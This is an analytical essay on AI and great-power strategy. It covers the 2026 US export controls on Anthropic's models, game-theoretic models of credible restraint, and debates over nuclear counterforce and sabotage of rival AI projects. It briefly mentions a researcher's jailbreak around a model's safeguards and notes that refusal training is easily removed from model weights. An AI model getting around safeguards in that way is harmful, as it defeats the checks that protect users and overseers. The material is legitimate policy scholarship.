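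According to Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, officials seem to have been alarmed by a report from an Amazon researcher, which Amazon's chief executive passed on to the government. The researcher had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only minor, previously known software flaws, which other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

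The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the Commerce Department's action as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier AI model. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* identifies two provisions as its legal basis. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials tell a particular company that it needs a licence because its product might reach foreign military intelligence. Just Security notes that the department had regularly sent "is-informed" letters about chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China.

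It is unclear whether a court would have upheld the order. The models stayed on computers that Anthropic controlled, and foreign users only sent questions and received answers. According to an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog, it is unsettled whether answering such a question counts as an export. No court ruled on the order, because the two sides reached an accommodation first. On 26 June a second letter allowed selected "trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and let Anthropic's foreign employees return to it. On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*), and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

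So the government could take a product away from hundreds of millions of people within hours, without a hearing, and Anthropic complied although it thought the order was wrong. Anthropic had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a clear process set out in law, but it objected to how officials had used that power. Gold reports that the White House also asked OpenAI to restrict its upcoming GPT-5.6 model to a small group of approved partners, and that OpenAI agreed but objected to the arrangement as a long-term practice.

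The government had much less success in getting Anthropic to do something. The company's managers decided what to build, and they had refused certain military uses even when this lost them government business. A government can enforce a ban by threatening fines and prison, but it needs skilled people to cooperate if it wants to develop a model further or adapt it to its own purposes. It could try to seize the model and hire other engineers, but many of Anthropic's own might leave, and the seized version would soon fall behind. Anthropic would be less protected from such a seizure if the model could do the engineers' work.

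Both sides also had reasons to act moderately that might not apply to a decisive technology. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and could not easily defy the law. The government was dealing with a capability that other companies nearly had, and it could reverse its decision after two weeks without losing much. If officials believed that one company was about to gain power over the state, they would have a much stronger reason to take control of the company, and its managers would have a stronger reason to hide their progress.

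## Can a holder credibly promise not to use its advantage?

When a company and its government quarrel over a technology, as Anthropic and the Trump administration did, other countries can't easily tell whose promises to believe. They may not distinguish between the company and the government at all. Patell and Guest report that Chinese military researchers who studied AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, consistently linked the firm's abilities to the power of the American state. A rival that sees the two as linked wants to know what the whole country will do once it can dominate others.

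*Demonstrating Restraint* examines whether the United States could reassure its rivals by committing to restraint before it gains a decisive strategic advantage from AI. (CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy* uses "restraint" differently, to mean a foreign policy of taking on less abroad.) The promise is meant to benefit the United States by making rivals less likely to launch a preventive attack, which would do great harm even to a country likely to win the war.

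### Two kinds of holder

Patell and Guest model a future holder and one rival. The holder is either restrained and gains nothing from domination, or aggressive and gains *V*. Only the holder knows which. It first makes a promise, and would lose *m* by breaking it. The rival then attacks or waits. If it attacks, each side loses *c* and the game ends. If it waits, the holder gets the advantage and decides whether to use it. The rival loses *L* if it is dominated, and *L* is greater than *c*.

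| What happens | Restrained holder | Aggressive holder | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival attacks | −*c* | −*c* | −*c* |
| The rival waits and the holder dominates it | −*m* | *V* − *m* | −*L* |
| The rival waits and the holder keeps its promise | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At the last step, an aggressive holder gains *V* − *m* by breaking its promise and 0 by keeping it, so it keeps the promise only if the penalty *m* is at least as large as *V*, the value it places on domination. If domination is worth 50 to it and the penalty is 20, it breaks the promise and gains 30. Once the penalty reaches 50, the rival can safely wait whichever kind of holder it faces.

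A holder that refuses to promise suffers an attack and loses *c*, while one that promises gets at least 0 by keeping its word and may get more by breaking it. An aggressive holder therefore makes the same promise as a restrained one, so the rival cannot tell them apart by the promise alone.

The exception is an aggressive holder that fears its rival will catch up and become dangerous if the advantage goes unused. Suppose it values domination at 50, counts this danger as a loss of 20 and a war now as a loss of 10, and would face a penalty of 65 for breaking the promise. If it promised, it would end up with 50 − 65 = −15 by breaking its word or −20 by keeping it. Both are worse than war, so it refuses to promise and the rival attacks. In this case the signal does separate the two kinds of holder, but it saves only the restrained one from war. It also requires a penalty larger than the value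 of domination, which would be enough to restrain an aggressive holder that lacked this fear.

### How sure does the rival need to be?

Suppose the rival would lose 10 from a war and 100 from being dominated. If it sees a 5% chance that the holder will dominate it, its expected loss from waiting is 5, so it waits. It attacks if it thinks the chance is above 10%. A government that regards domination as its own destruction might put that loss at 1,000, and would attack if the chance were above 1%.

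These thresholds assume that the advantage is certain to arrive. If the rival thinks the chance is only 30%, the threshold in the first example rises from 10% to about 33%, and modest reassurance can be enough to prevent an attack. For example, a set of measures might lower the rival's estimate of the chance of aggression from 40% to 30%. If the advantage is certain, the rival's expected loss from waiting falls from 40 to 30. That is still more than the 10 it would lose by attacking, so it attacks in both cases. If the advantage has a 30% chance of arriving, the expected loss falls from 12 to 9, so the rival waits instead of attacking.

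The rival may also doubt that an attack would work. In the model an attack always succeeds, but if it had only an even chance of stopping the holder, the 10% threshold would double to 20%. A failed attack might also turn a restrained holder into an aggressive one. And if the rival expects to catch up eventually, the holder only has to keep its promise until then.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers without concrete evidence of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which may lower the risk of preventive war but also leads them to neglect the risk of AI escaping control. Any reduction in the risk of war lasts only while governments doubt that superintelligence is possible, and the holder's engineers may be about to demonstrate that it is.

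### Promises that come due later

The holder has to keep its promise when it is strongest. Patell and Guest call this the power-shift problem, which is closely related to the commitment problem in Powell's models. A penalty that looks huge today may be trivial by the time it would be imposed. A fine of $1 trillion is roughly 3% of current annual US output, but would be 0.3% of the output of an economy ten times as large.

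The holder's intentions can also change, which they call the type-shift problem. Voters may replace a restrained president with an aggressive one, or the same president may change as domination comes within reach, much as Cotton-Barratt fears. With the numbers above, a rival that is sure of the holder's good intentions today will still attack if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that they will eventually change. A 3% risk each year adds up to more than 10% within four years.

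Patell and Guest argue in an appendix that a change in the holder's intentions can undermine even a promise backed by a sufficient penalty. That seems only partly right. If the penalty outweighs what even an aggressive holder would gain from domination, a holder that turns aggressive still has no reason to break its promise. Changing intentions matter when the rival is relying on the holder's character, or when new leaders value domination more than those who set the penalty expected.

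### Four ways to pay for a promise

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) distinguished two ways a government can make a statement costly enough to be believed. It can tie its hands, so that it will suffer if it breaks its word, or it can sink costs by spending something immediately. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) added two more by considering when the government incurs the costs and whether they depend on what it does later.

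| Kind of cost | When the holder pays | Example | Can it restrain an aggressive holder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that voters would punish it for breaking | Yes, if the penalty is large enough |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Money already spent on AI safeguards | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever it does | Years of further spending on safeguards | No |
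| Reducible | Now, with a refund if it keeps the promise | A deposit with a third party | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |

Sunk costs fail to make a promise of restraint credible because an aggressive holder gains more by avoiding war than a restrained one does. Both avoid the damage, but the aggressive holder also gets its chance to dominate. If domination is worth 50 and war would do 10 in damage, only a payment of more than 60 would stop an aggressive holder from imitating a restrained one, and a restrained holder would never pay that much to avoid 10 in damage. Installment costs fail for the same reason, and a holder that has become dominant might stop paying.

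Tying hands can work in principle, because the holder is punished only if it breaks its word. But it is hard to find anyone who would punish it. American voters may not want to punish a president for breaking a promise to a hostile government, especially if the country seems to have gained. Foreign governments usually punish one another over many later dealings, which a dominant holder may no longer need. Patell and Guest think the holder would still lose something by breaking its promise, since a country might prefer being admired to ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to make the promise credible.

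A deposit avoids this difficulty, because the holder loses something concrete whether or not anyone is angry. Reducible costs also did best in Quek's experiments. In December 2017, 1,707 American adults read about a country that threatened war over some territory and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. The threat cost the country 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable than no cost for all four kinds of cost, but a cost of 2 did so only for reducible costs.

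However, the experiments concerned threats to fight, and the participants had no information about what the country might gain by breaking its word. A government whose survival was at stake would pay close attention to that gain.

### Rules inside the holder's government

Patell and Guest hope several weak measures together might reassure a rival that is already uncertain. The United States could appoint military leaders with a record of caution, or require AI developers to include respect for other countries' sovereignty in their *model specifications*, the documents that set out how an AI system should behave. It could also use regular diplomacy. Private assurances are easy to give, so they prove little, but frequent meetings help the rival notice if the holder's intentions are changing.

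Congress could make it harder for a president to attack alone. Under the War Powers Resolution, a president who sends forces into hostilities must report to Congress within 48 hours and normally has to withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that bombing Libya did not count as "hostilities", so the limit did not apply. A bill introduced in 2014 would have required consultation over combat by members of the armed forces that lasted, or was expected to last, more than a week. An attack using AI-designed weapons might involve no soldiers and be over in a day, so the bill might not have covered it. Secret operations are even harder to control, because the president can limit notice of them to eight congressional leaders.

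Better laws could close some of these gaps, but they would not stop a president and Congress who agreed to break the promise. Rivals might also take new rules for AI weapons as a sign that such weapons were close, which would increase the fear the rules were meant to reduce.

### Taking away the option

A more radical approach is to make domination impossible, or to attach an automatic penalty to it. A holder might build its AI systems without the most dangerous abilities, or build them to refuse to use those abilities against other countries. Developers do not know how to make such refusals reliable, and anyone who has a model's weights can easily remove them. The rival would therefore have to check the original system and confirm that nobody had altered it since. It would also have to be sure that the holder had no secret system, which might require tracking most of the large computing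 centres in the country.

Even a system that never helped with an attack might make discoveries that people could turn into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Patell and Guest consider requiring each system to refuse to help build such a successor. They warn that this would be extremely difficult and could make faulty AI harder to correct, because the developers would have deliberately made part of its behaviour permanent.

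In an *escrow*, a third party holds assets and returns them only if the owner keeps an agreement. Greek states did something similar in the Peloponnesian Wars when they exchanged hostages, whom the other side would kill if their city broke the peace (Reiter 2025, *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*). A holder could deposit money, but if it got the money back on a fixed date, it could attack the next day. Computer chips may work better. The holder could keep many of its chips in another country and use them remotely, while the host remained able to seize or destroy them.

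The rival would need to know how many chips the holder had at home, because a deposit of 5% of the holder's computing power would not restrain it much. The rival would also have to trust the host to act on a breach before the holder could recover the chips by force. If domination is worth 50 to the holder and the deposit is worth 60, a one-in-three chance of keeping the deposit after a breach reduces the expected penalty to 40. That is less than the gain from domination, so the promise fails.

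*Active shields*, an idea that Patell and Guest take from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The rival would have to verify that each weapon had this limit, that nobody could remove it, and that the holder was not building unrestricted weapons elsewhere. The shields would also need to make up most of the holder's arsenal. The holder would have reason to fool the weapons' sensors by faking an attack on itself, and the rival would have reason to hide a real attack from them. A missile that shuts down when it enters a certain country's airspace is easier to design, since it only has to detect its own location. But it could not be used to retaliate against that country, so a holder that relied on nuclear deterrence would not accept this limit on all its missiles.

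A purely defensive weapon may still alarm a rival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that some analysts worry AI could help build an impenetrable missile defence, which would take away the rival's ability to retaliate. Any ordinary weapons the holder kept would then become more dangerous.

*Automatic degradation* would lock or destroy some of the holder's own key assets if there were evidence that the holder had struck first. For example, it could cut the power to the holder's military data centres. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran is a partial precedent. If one of the parties reported serious non-compliance to the UN Security Council, sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, but enforcement was not automatic, and Russia and China refused to accept that the sanctions were back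 in force.

A machine could impose the penalty without waiting for governments to agree, but the rival would have to verify that the machine worked and that the holder had no important assets outside its reach. The holder would worry that somebody might fake evidence of an attack to disable its defences. An override would protect the holder from false alarms, but would also let it escape the penalty after a real attack.

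Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such devices today. Reiter argues that states generally avoid tying their hands, even when theory recommends it, because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. He is writing about promises to fight, and a promise not to attack doesn't carry that danger. But a government that disables its own weapons also gives up flexibility and would probably be just as reluctant.

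### Did the United States bind itself after 1945?

Ikenberry (2000) offers a more hopeful precedent in *After Victory*. A state that has just won a great war can dominate weaker states, abandon them, or build a lasting order with them. To build such an order, it has to calm their fears of being dominated or abandoned, and Ikenberry thinks it can do this by joining institutions that limit its own power. He considers American policy after 1945 the most developed example. Roland's (2003) review of the book quotes his description of stable orders as having "low returns to power and high returns to institutions". In the restraint model, such an order would lower *V* as well as raise *m*, because the strongest state could get much of what it wanted without dominating anyone.

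Ikenberry's main evidence is that the American postwar order survived the collapse of the Soviet Union. Many realists, who explain state behaviour mainly by power, expected alliances such as NATO to lose influence afterwards. In *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order*, Ikenberry argued that these realists had overlooked how far institutions bind their members.

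The realist Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised Ikenberry's book but doubted that "binding institutions" such as NATO and the World Trade Organization work as Ikenberry claims. There is good reason for doubt, because the United States has a veto in the Security Council and has ignored institutions when they got in its way. In 1971 President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold without consulting the allies whose currencies depended on the arrangement, and in 2003 the United States invaded Iraq without the Council's authorisation. Ikenberry's *Reflections on After victory* (2019) returned to the argument in light of the Iraq War and the rise of China. NATO's survival counts against the realist forecast, but its members may have stayed because they had little to gain by leaving, without believing that the alliance restrained the United States.

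Even if Ikenberry is right about America's allies, a holder mainly needs to reassure its rivals. Glaser (2019) criticises the idea of a liberal international order for focusing on relations among members and neglecting relations with states outside it. The Soviet Union was outside NATO and saw it as a threat. The Baruch Plan, which would have bound the United States and the Soviet Union together, never took effect.

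Joining an institution could still signal good intentions. *International Institutions* (Martin 2010) treats signalling and commitment as separate ways institutions may influence states. But in the restraint model, an aggressive holder would join as readily as a restrained one, so joining would not reveal the holder's intentions. A rival could rely on the institution only if it made domination unprofitable.

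### Sharing instead of promising

A rival needs promises less if it has the technology too. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that the size of the gap matters more than who reaches superintelligence first, and that China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI remains nearly as good as America's. Suppose a rival sees a 20% chance that the holder is aggressive, and rates the harm of war at 10 and of domination at 100. If an aggressive holder is certain to succeed, the expected harm of waiting is 20, so the rival attacks. If sharing the technology cuts an aggressive holder's chance of success to 40%, the expected harm of waiting falls to 8, so the rival waits even though it trusts the holder no more than before.

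The sharing has to be hard to reverse. Access to a model on the holder's computers gives a rival little protection, because the holder can switch it off, as Anthropic did for all its users in June 2026. Weights that the rival can run on its own chips would be much harder to take back. But the rival is a possible enemy that could use the weights against the holder or weaker countries, and the holder could not undo the transfer by changing its policy later.

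The holder could keep the technology but promise to share the gains with its rival, such as new medicines or part of its profits. The rival would discount that promise too. Suppose only a restrained holder would pay. A rival that sees a 20% chance of aggression then needs an expected gain of at least 12.5 from a restrained holder before it prefers waiting to war, and at a 50% chance it needs 80. Promised gains therefore work best on a rival that already trusts the holder fairly well. Paying in advance avoids this problem, but the rival could take the money and attack anyway.

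Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes combining mutual restraint and assurances with resilience, instead of threatening preventive war. A rival can build resilience without trusting anyone. If it would have attacked once the chance of aggression by the holder passed 10%, and better defences reduced its loss from that aggression from 100 to 40, it would now wait until the chance passed 25%. A restrained holder could help it build those defences at less risk than sharing the whole technology, although some of them might also protect the rival if it later attacked.

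## Would advanced AI give its first holder a decisive advantage, and would rivals attack to prevent it?

Rivals need reassurance only if they think advanced AI could let its holder dominate them. In the debate over whether it could, *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) usually means AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks, and *superintelligence* means AI far better than people at nearly all of them, though both terms are loosely defined. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent and examines what it would do for the United States and China. He concludes that building AGI would not by itself make either country dominant. The country would also have to use AGI to do valuable tasks more cheaply than it could by other means, and that might not work in some cases.

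### How a lead in AI could become dominance

The quickest way to gain a decisive advantage is to use AI for AI research. Once AI systems can do most of the work of improving AI, having a better system is like having a larger and more talented research staff, which can then build a better system again. Oscar Delaney of IAPS describes how a small lead could grow this way until the leader could interfere with other countries' AI programmes and build an industrial and then a military advantage.

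The process accelerates only if research doesn't get harder too quickly. Tom Davidson and his colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, made this a central issue in their 2025 work on AI progress. Suppose the amount of research AI can do grows in proportion to the quality of its software, and each doubling of the total research done so far doubles that quality *r* times. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling of quality takes 11% less time than the one before, and if *r* is 2, it takes 29% less. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the one before, so progress slows down even though AI is doing the research.

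Experiments also limit how much AI can speed up a project. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale points out that even an infinitely capable AI would have to wait for people to run tests and report the results. If experiments take up 40% of a project's time and AI makes everything else instantaneous, the project finishes at most 2.5 times as fast.

Economic growth could also turn a small lead into a large one, as Davidson argued in another 2025 essay for Forethought. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. If growth accelerates, a constant head start produces a widening gap, as with Bostrom's two AI projects. Suppose an economy's first doubling takes four years and each later one takes half as long as the last. If two countries follow this path a year apart, the leader is 19% larger when its rival starts and nearly five times as large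 less than seven years later. Real economies would eventually run short of energy or materials, and the rival could catch up by trading or copying.

New weapons would be a more direct route. In March 2025 Jim Mitre of RAND, an American research organisation, told a Senate committee that AGI might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). According to an OpenAI paper on international security, neither their organisation nor their experience has prepared governments for a century's worth of military science every decade. At that pace, a rival two years behind in research would be missing what now takes twenty years to discover. The gap on the battlefield would be smaller, since armed forces need time to build new weapons and learn to use them.

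Cyber operations need no factories, so a holder could probably use them sooner. The holder might slow other countries' AI projects or try to disable the networks that carry orders to nuclear forces. But rivals have some good defences. Delaney notes that a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and a rival with slightly weaker AI can use it to find and repair many of the software flaws that the holder could exploit.

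*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that a country with sole possession of superintelligence might overwhelm others as the Conquistadors overwhelmed the Aztecs. Unlike the Aztecs, who had no way to hurt Spain, China and Russia could destroy American cities with nuclear weapons. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a holder might be able to dominate those without a nuclear ally's protection long before it could dominate another nuclear power.

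### Could AI defeat nuclear retaliation?

Wealth and better conventional forces don't remove the threat of nuclear retaliation. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment observed that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States still has limited leverage over Russia on the issues that matter most to it. He and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, describe three ways a state could take away a rival's ability to retaliate: destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons in a first strike, cut the communications that would carry the order to retaliate, or build defences that could stop the missiles.

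They think submarines would be the hardest targets. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, and seawater blocks radar, so searchers depend mostly on sound. Modern submarines are so quiet that they have occasionally collided without detecting each other. AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones. But covering the oceans would take an enormous number of sensors, some of them in waters the rival controls. The rival could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines to create false targets.

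An attacker also has to find all of its rival's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose the rival has five submarines at sea and 100 mobile launchers, the large trucks that carry nuclear missiles. If the attacker has an independent 95% chance of destroying each submarine, it has a 77% chance of destroying all five. If it has an independent 99% chance of destroying each launcher, it has only a 37% chance of destroying all 100. Its chance of destroying every submarine and launcher is then about 28%. Winter-Levy says that a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed one could lose many cities.

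A president would also have to believe the system's estimates. Lalwani doubts that a president would unquestioningly accept a claim that AI had located every Chinese weapon with complete certainty. Nobody could properly test the claim without starting the war.

Winter-Levy allows that temporary opportunities might appear. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow stretches of sea to reach the open ocean. But the Soviet Union still had missiles on land, and the United States did not attack. He cites an analysis by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years. That forecast and most of Winter-Levy's own case depend on rivals having time to respond to new methods of detection.

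pimpale thinks a disarming strike could become technically feasible by the mid-2030s. His scenario assumes that AI progress continues at roughly its recent pace, that AI comes to automate most programming and nearly all routine office work, and that either the United States or China gains a significant lead. The leader then uses AI to design, integrate and produce military hardware at a small fraction of today's cost. pimpale estimates that it would need two to five years to prepare the strike after gaining a sufficient lead.

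The scenario works best as a surprise attack in peacetime, when most missiles, bombers and mobile launchers are at known bases and only a few submarines are at sea. Some of the attacker's weapons could arrive in under ten minutes, but pimpale thinks the other side's leaders would need at least fifteen minutes to assess the situation and order a response. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might reduce civilian deaths from millions to tens of thousands, and he fears this would make leaders more willing to consider such an attack.

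Missile defence has to stop whatever survives, and current American defences are far too weak for this. By pimpale's figures, the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting its target. If it fired four at each warhead, it could engage only 11, with about a 63% chance of stopping them all. To stop 200 warheads with 99% confidence, it would need about 2,600 interceptors of the same quality. pimpale imagines thousands of cheap interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in space, which a superpower could afford within an ordinary defence budget if AI lowers costs enough. But these calculations treat each miss as independent. A decoy that fools one interceptor will probably fool the next, so adding interceptors may help less than the calculations suggest.

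pimpale concedes that it is easier to preserve the ability to retaliate than to build a defence against retaliation. He expects the attacker to win anyway because its stronger AI would let it answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could adapt. That might be true of software or sensor design, but a rival doesn't need advanced AI to keep more submarines at sea or disperse its trucks. Launching 100,000 interceptors would also give it years of warning. The attacker could hide their purpose, but it would then be relying on nobody discovering the secret. pimpale makes a reasonable case that known physics doesn't rule out a disarming strike. He is less convincing that a nuclear rival would leave its forces exposed while the attacker prepared one.

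So the first holder of AGI would probably gain a large military advantage over other nuclear powers but remain unable to disarm them for several years. This estimate could be wrong if progress is very rapid, especially if AI finds an unanticipated method of detection. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (RAND, 2025) contains conflicting views on whether AGI would change the nuclear balance.

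Fear of a disarming strike could be dangerous even if the strike wouldn't work. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that states confident in their ability to retaliate are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI in their nuclear forces. He discusses specific uses such as early warning, not AGI. An algorithm that detects missile launches would have to learn mainly from simulated attacks because there are hardly any real ones, so it might fail in unexpected ways. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. A government that expected to lose its missiles within ten minutes might not give an officer time to make that judgment.

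Horowitz expects the danger to change over time, because people tend to trust a new technology too much during the early hype and may trust it too little after it has improved. A rival that rushed to adopt automated warning systems because it feared the holder's progress would be doing so when overconfidence was most likely.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to act before any state reaches superintelligence. If the leading developer lost control of its AI, everyone would be in danger, and if it kept control, it could dominate its rivals. Rivals therefore have a reason to disable the project in either case, through covert interference, cyberattacks or, if necessary, physical force. Knowing this, no state openly tries to gain a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), after the Cold War's "mutual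 assured destruction". They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage. They want governments to make it more stable.

Delaney divides the argument into three steps. He gives about a 70% chance that China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it delays American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack. He also gives a 60% chance that the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will work as described. The result would be about 51% if all three estimates were 80%, and about 13% if all three were 50%.

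*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) was an early critique of MAIM. Mazarr, who has since repeated and extended its objections, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing power is still concentrated in relatively few places, and that even successful defences would slow the leader down. Both could be right, because disabling AI development across a whole country takes far more than setting back its leading project by six months.

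Delaying the leader by six months could still let the rival catch up, because measured gaps between AI developers have often been only a few months. But the leader would probably sabotage the rival's project in return, so the gap might stay the same while both progressed more slowly.

### What would trigger an attack?

In the Cold War, each side threatened to retaliate after a nuclear attack, which it could hardly mistake for anything else. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses this logic because governments would have to strike first, based on their estimate of what a rival's AI systems are about to achieve.

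It would be difficult to estimate how advanced a rival's AI is. According to the Modern War Institute at West Point, Washington could detect the Soviet nuclear test in 1949 much more easily than it can judge the state of a rival's technology today. Even with radioactive debris as proof, some senior officials refused to believe that the American nuclear monopoly had ended. An AI project may leave no comparable evidence, and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised many Americans who had been following the competition closely.

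The longer a rival monitors the leader, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. Suppose that each month a rival has a 2% chance of wrongly concluding that the leader is about to reach a decisive breakthrough. Over five years, it has about a 70% chance of at least one false alarm. If it waits for a second, independent warning with the same error rate in the same month, the chance falls to about 2.4%, but it is more likely to act too late when the danger is real. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" because each side would watch the other intensely without knowing when the critical moment had arrived.

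There is also no obvious red line. Automating AI research is one candidate, but Delaney points out that it happens by degrees. A leader could expand its computing power slowly enough that no single step seemed worth a war. He replies that uncertainty can deter. Russia, for example, avoids flying too deep into NATO airspace without knowing exactly what would get an aircraft shot down. He adds that a rival could begin with minor cyberattacks, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

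His second reply is stronger than his first. NATO can shoot down a single aircraft at fairly low risk, but an open attack on another nuclear power's territory is much harder to threaten convincingly. Limited cyberattacks are already common between states, but the leader might tolerate them. If they failed, the rival would have to choose between giving up and doing something far more dangerous.

MAIM is most plausible if AI progresses at an intermediate speed. If progress is very fast, the leader may become strong enough to prevent an attack before the rival decides to launch one. The rival has no reason to attack if progress is so slow that it can copy each advance. Delaney thinks China would probably have time to notice and respond if the transition took between a few months and a few years.

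### A game in which sabotage wins

The United States and China may each gain by sabotaging the other's AI, even if both would be better off leaving it alone. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation brings the highest economic growth but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. The payoffs below are illustrative and are not Root's. The first number in each cell is for the United States and the second is for China.

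| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| The United States cooperates | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| The United States sabotages | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 5 by sabotaging and 4 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 2 by sabotaging and 1 by cooperating. Sabotage is therefore *dominant*, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other side does. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries sabotage and get 2, although each would get 4 if both cooperated.

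Repetition usually makes cooperation easier. If each country cooperates until the other sabotages it, then responds with sabotage every year after that, both should cooperate as long as they value a payoff next year at least a third as much as the same payoff this year. Root's later models, however, add "wonder weapons", repeated play and pre-emptive strikes, and he finds that each strengthens the incentives to compete.

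A wonder weapon may explain why repeated interaction doesn't lead to cooperation. If sabotaging a cooperative opponent has a payoff of 20 because it secures such a weapon, cooperation can last only if both countries value next year's payoff at least about 89% as much as this year's. If the weapon also eliminates the loser as a competitor, nobody is left to retaliate, and even very patient countries will prefer sabotage.

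Root finally adds shared dangers, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it, which can create conditions for cooperation. If any sabotage costs both countries an additional 2, perhaps because they become more secretive and take less care, sabotaging a cooperative opponent is now worth 3, and cooperating is better. But against an opponent that sabotages, a country gets −1 if it cooperates and 0 if it sabotages. The result is a coordination game with two equilibria, mutual cooperation and mutual sabotage.

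The risk of retaliation has an even stronger effect. If retaliation harms only the country that committed the sabotage, and the expected loss per act is more than 1, cooperation becomes dominant. Whether sabotage is dominant therefore depends heavily on how the victim would respond, which is what MAIM's supporters and critics disagree about.

### Before the monopoly or during it?

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios for preventive war. It judges the probability of war to be low in absolute terms, but finds an attack more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than when another is trying to prevent one. RAND's version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reports the same findings.

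This fits the bargaining models, in which the holder becomes the declining side once the technology exists. Before then, a rival has to risk nuclear retaliation to prevent an advantage that may never appear. AGI may also reduce the damage the holder would suffer in a war, for example by improving its missile defences.

Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is compatible with Delaney's 25% because theirs is about war, whereas Delaney would count a campaign of cyberattacks that delayed American AI by six months.

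Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarises the RAND study as finding that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a dilemma for anyone who advises governments, because explaining how much AI could change might increase the danger of a preventive attack, but not explaining it would leave officials unprepared. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* adds that uncertainty about AGI may discourage leaders from taking great risks but might also strengthen the pressure to act.

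### Surviving the transition

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that expecting the winner of the AI race to dominate is itself dangerous. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt, prepare defences against a rival's new AI-enabled weapons, and keep as many options open as possible. Their strategy aims neither to win the race nor to slow it down.

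The name comes from nuclear strategy. In the 1950s both superpowers feared a surprise attack that would destroy their weapons before they could respond. By the late 1960s their forces were much more likely to survive one, so leaders no longer had to decide everything in the first minutes of a crisis. In a RAND podcast (2026), Frelinger said this made the system more tolerant of errors and misunderstandings. Mueller compared the path to AGI to running river rapids, where governments can steer only a little and cannot see very far ahead.

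Resilience would reduce a rival's hope of stopping the leader with a quick attack. But it might also make a rival that feared domination more desperate, since its less drastic options would no longer work. Delaney points out that people who want MAIM to succeed should prefer AI projects that rivals can observe and sabotage, while people who want the United States to race ahead should prefer well-protected ones. Frelinger and Mueller's plan suits a world in which AGI's advantage grows gradually. If the advantage were sudden and decisive, protecting the leader's data centres would help the leader reach the point its rivals feared.

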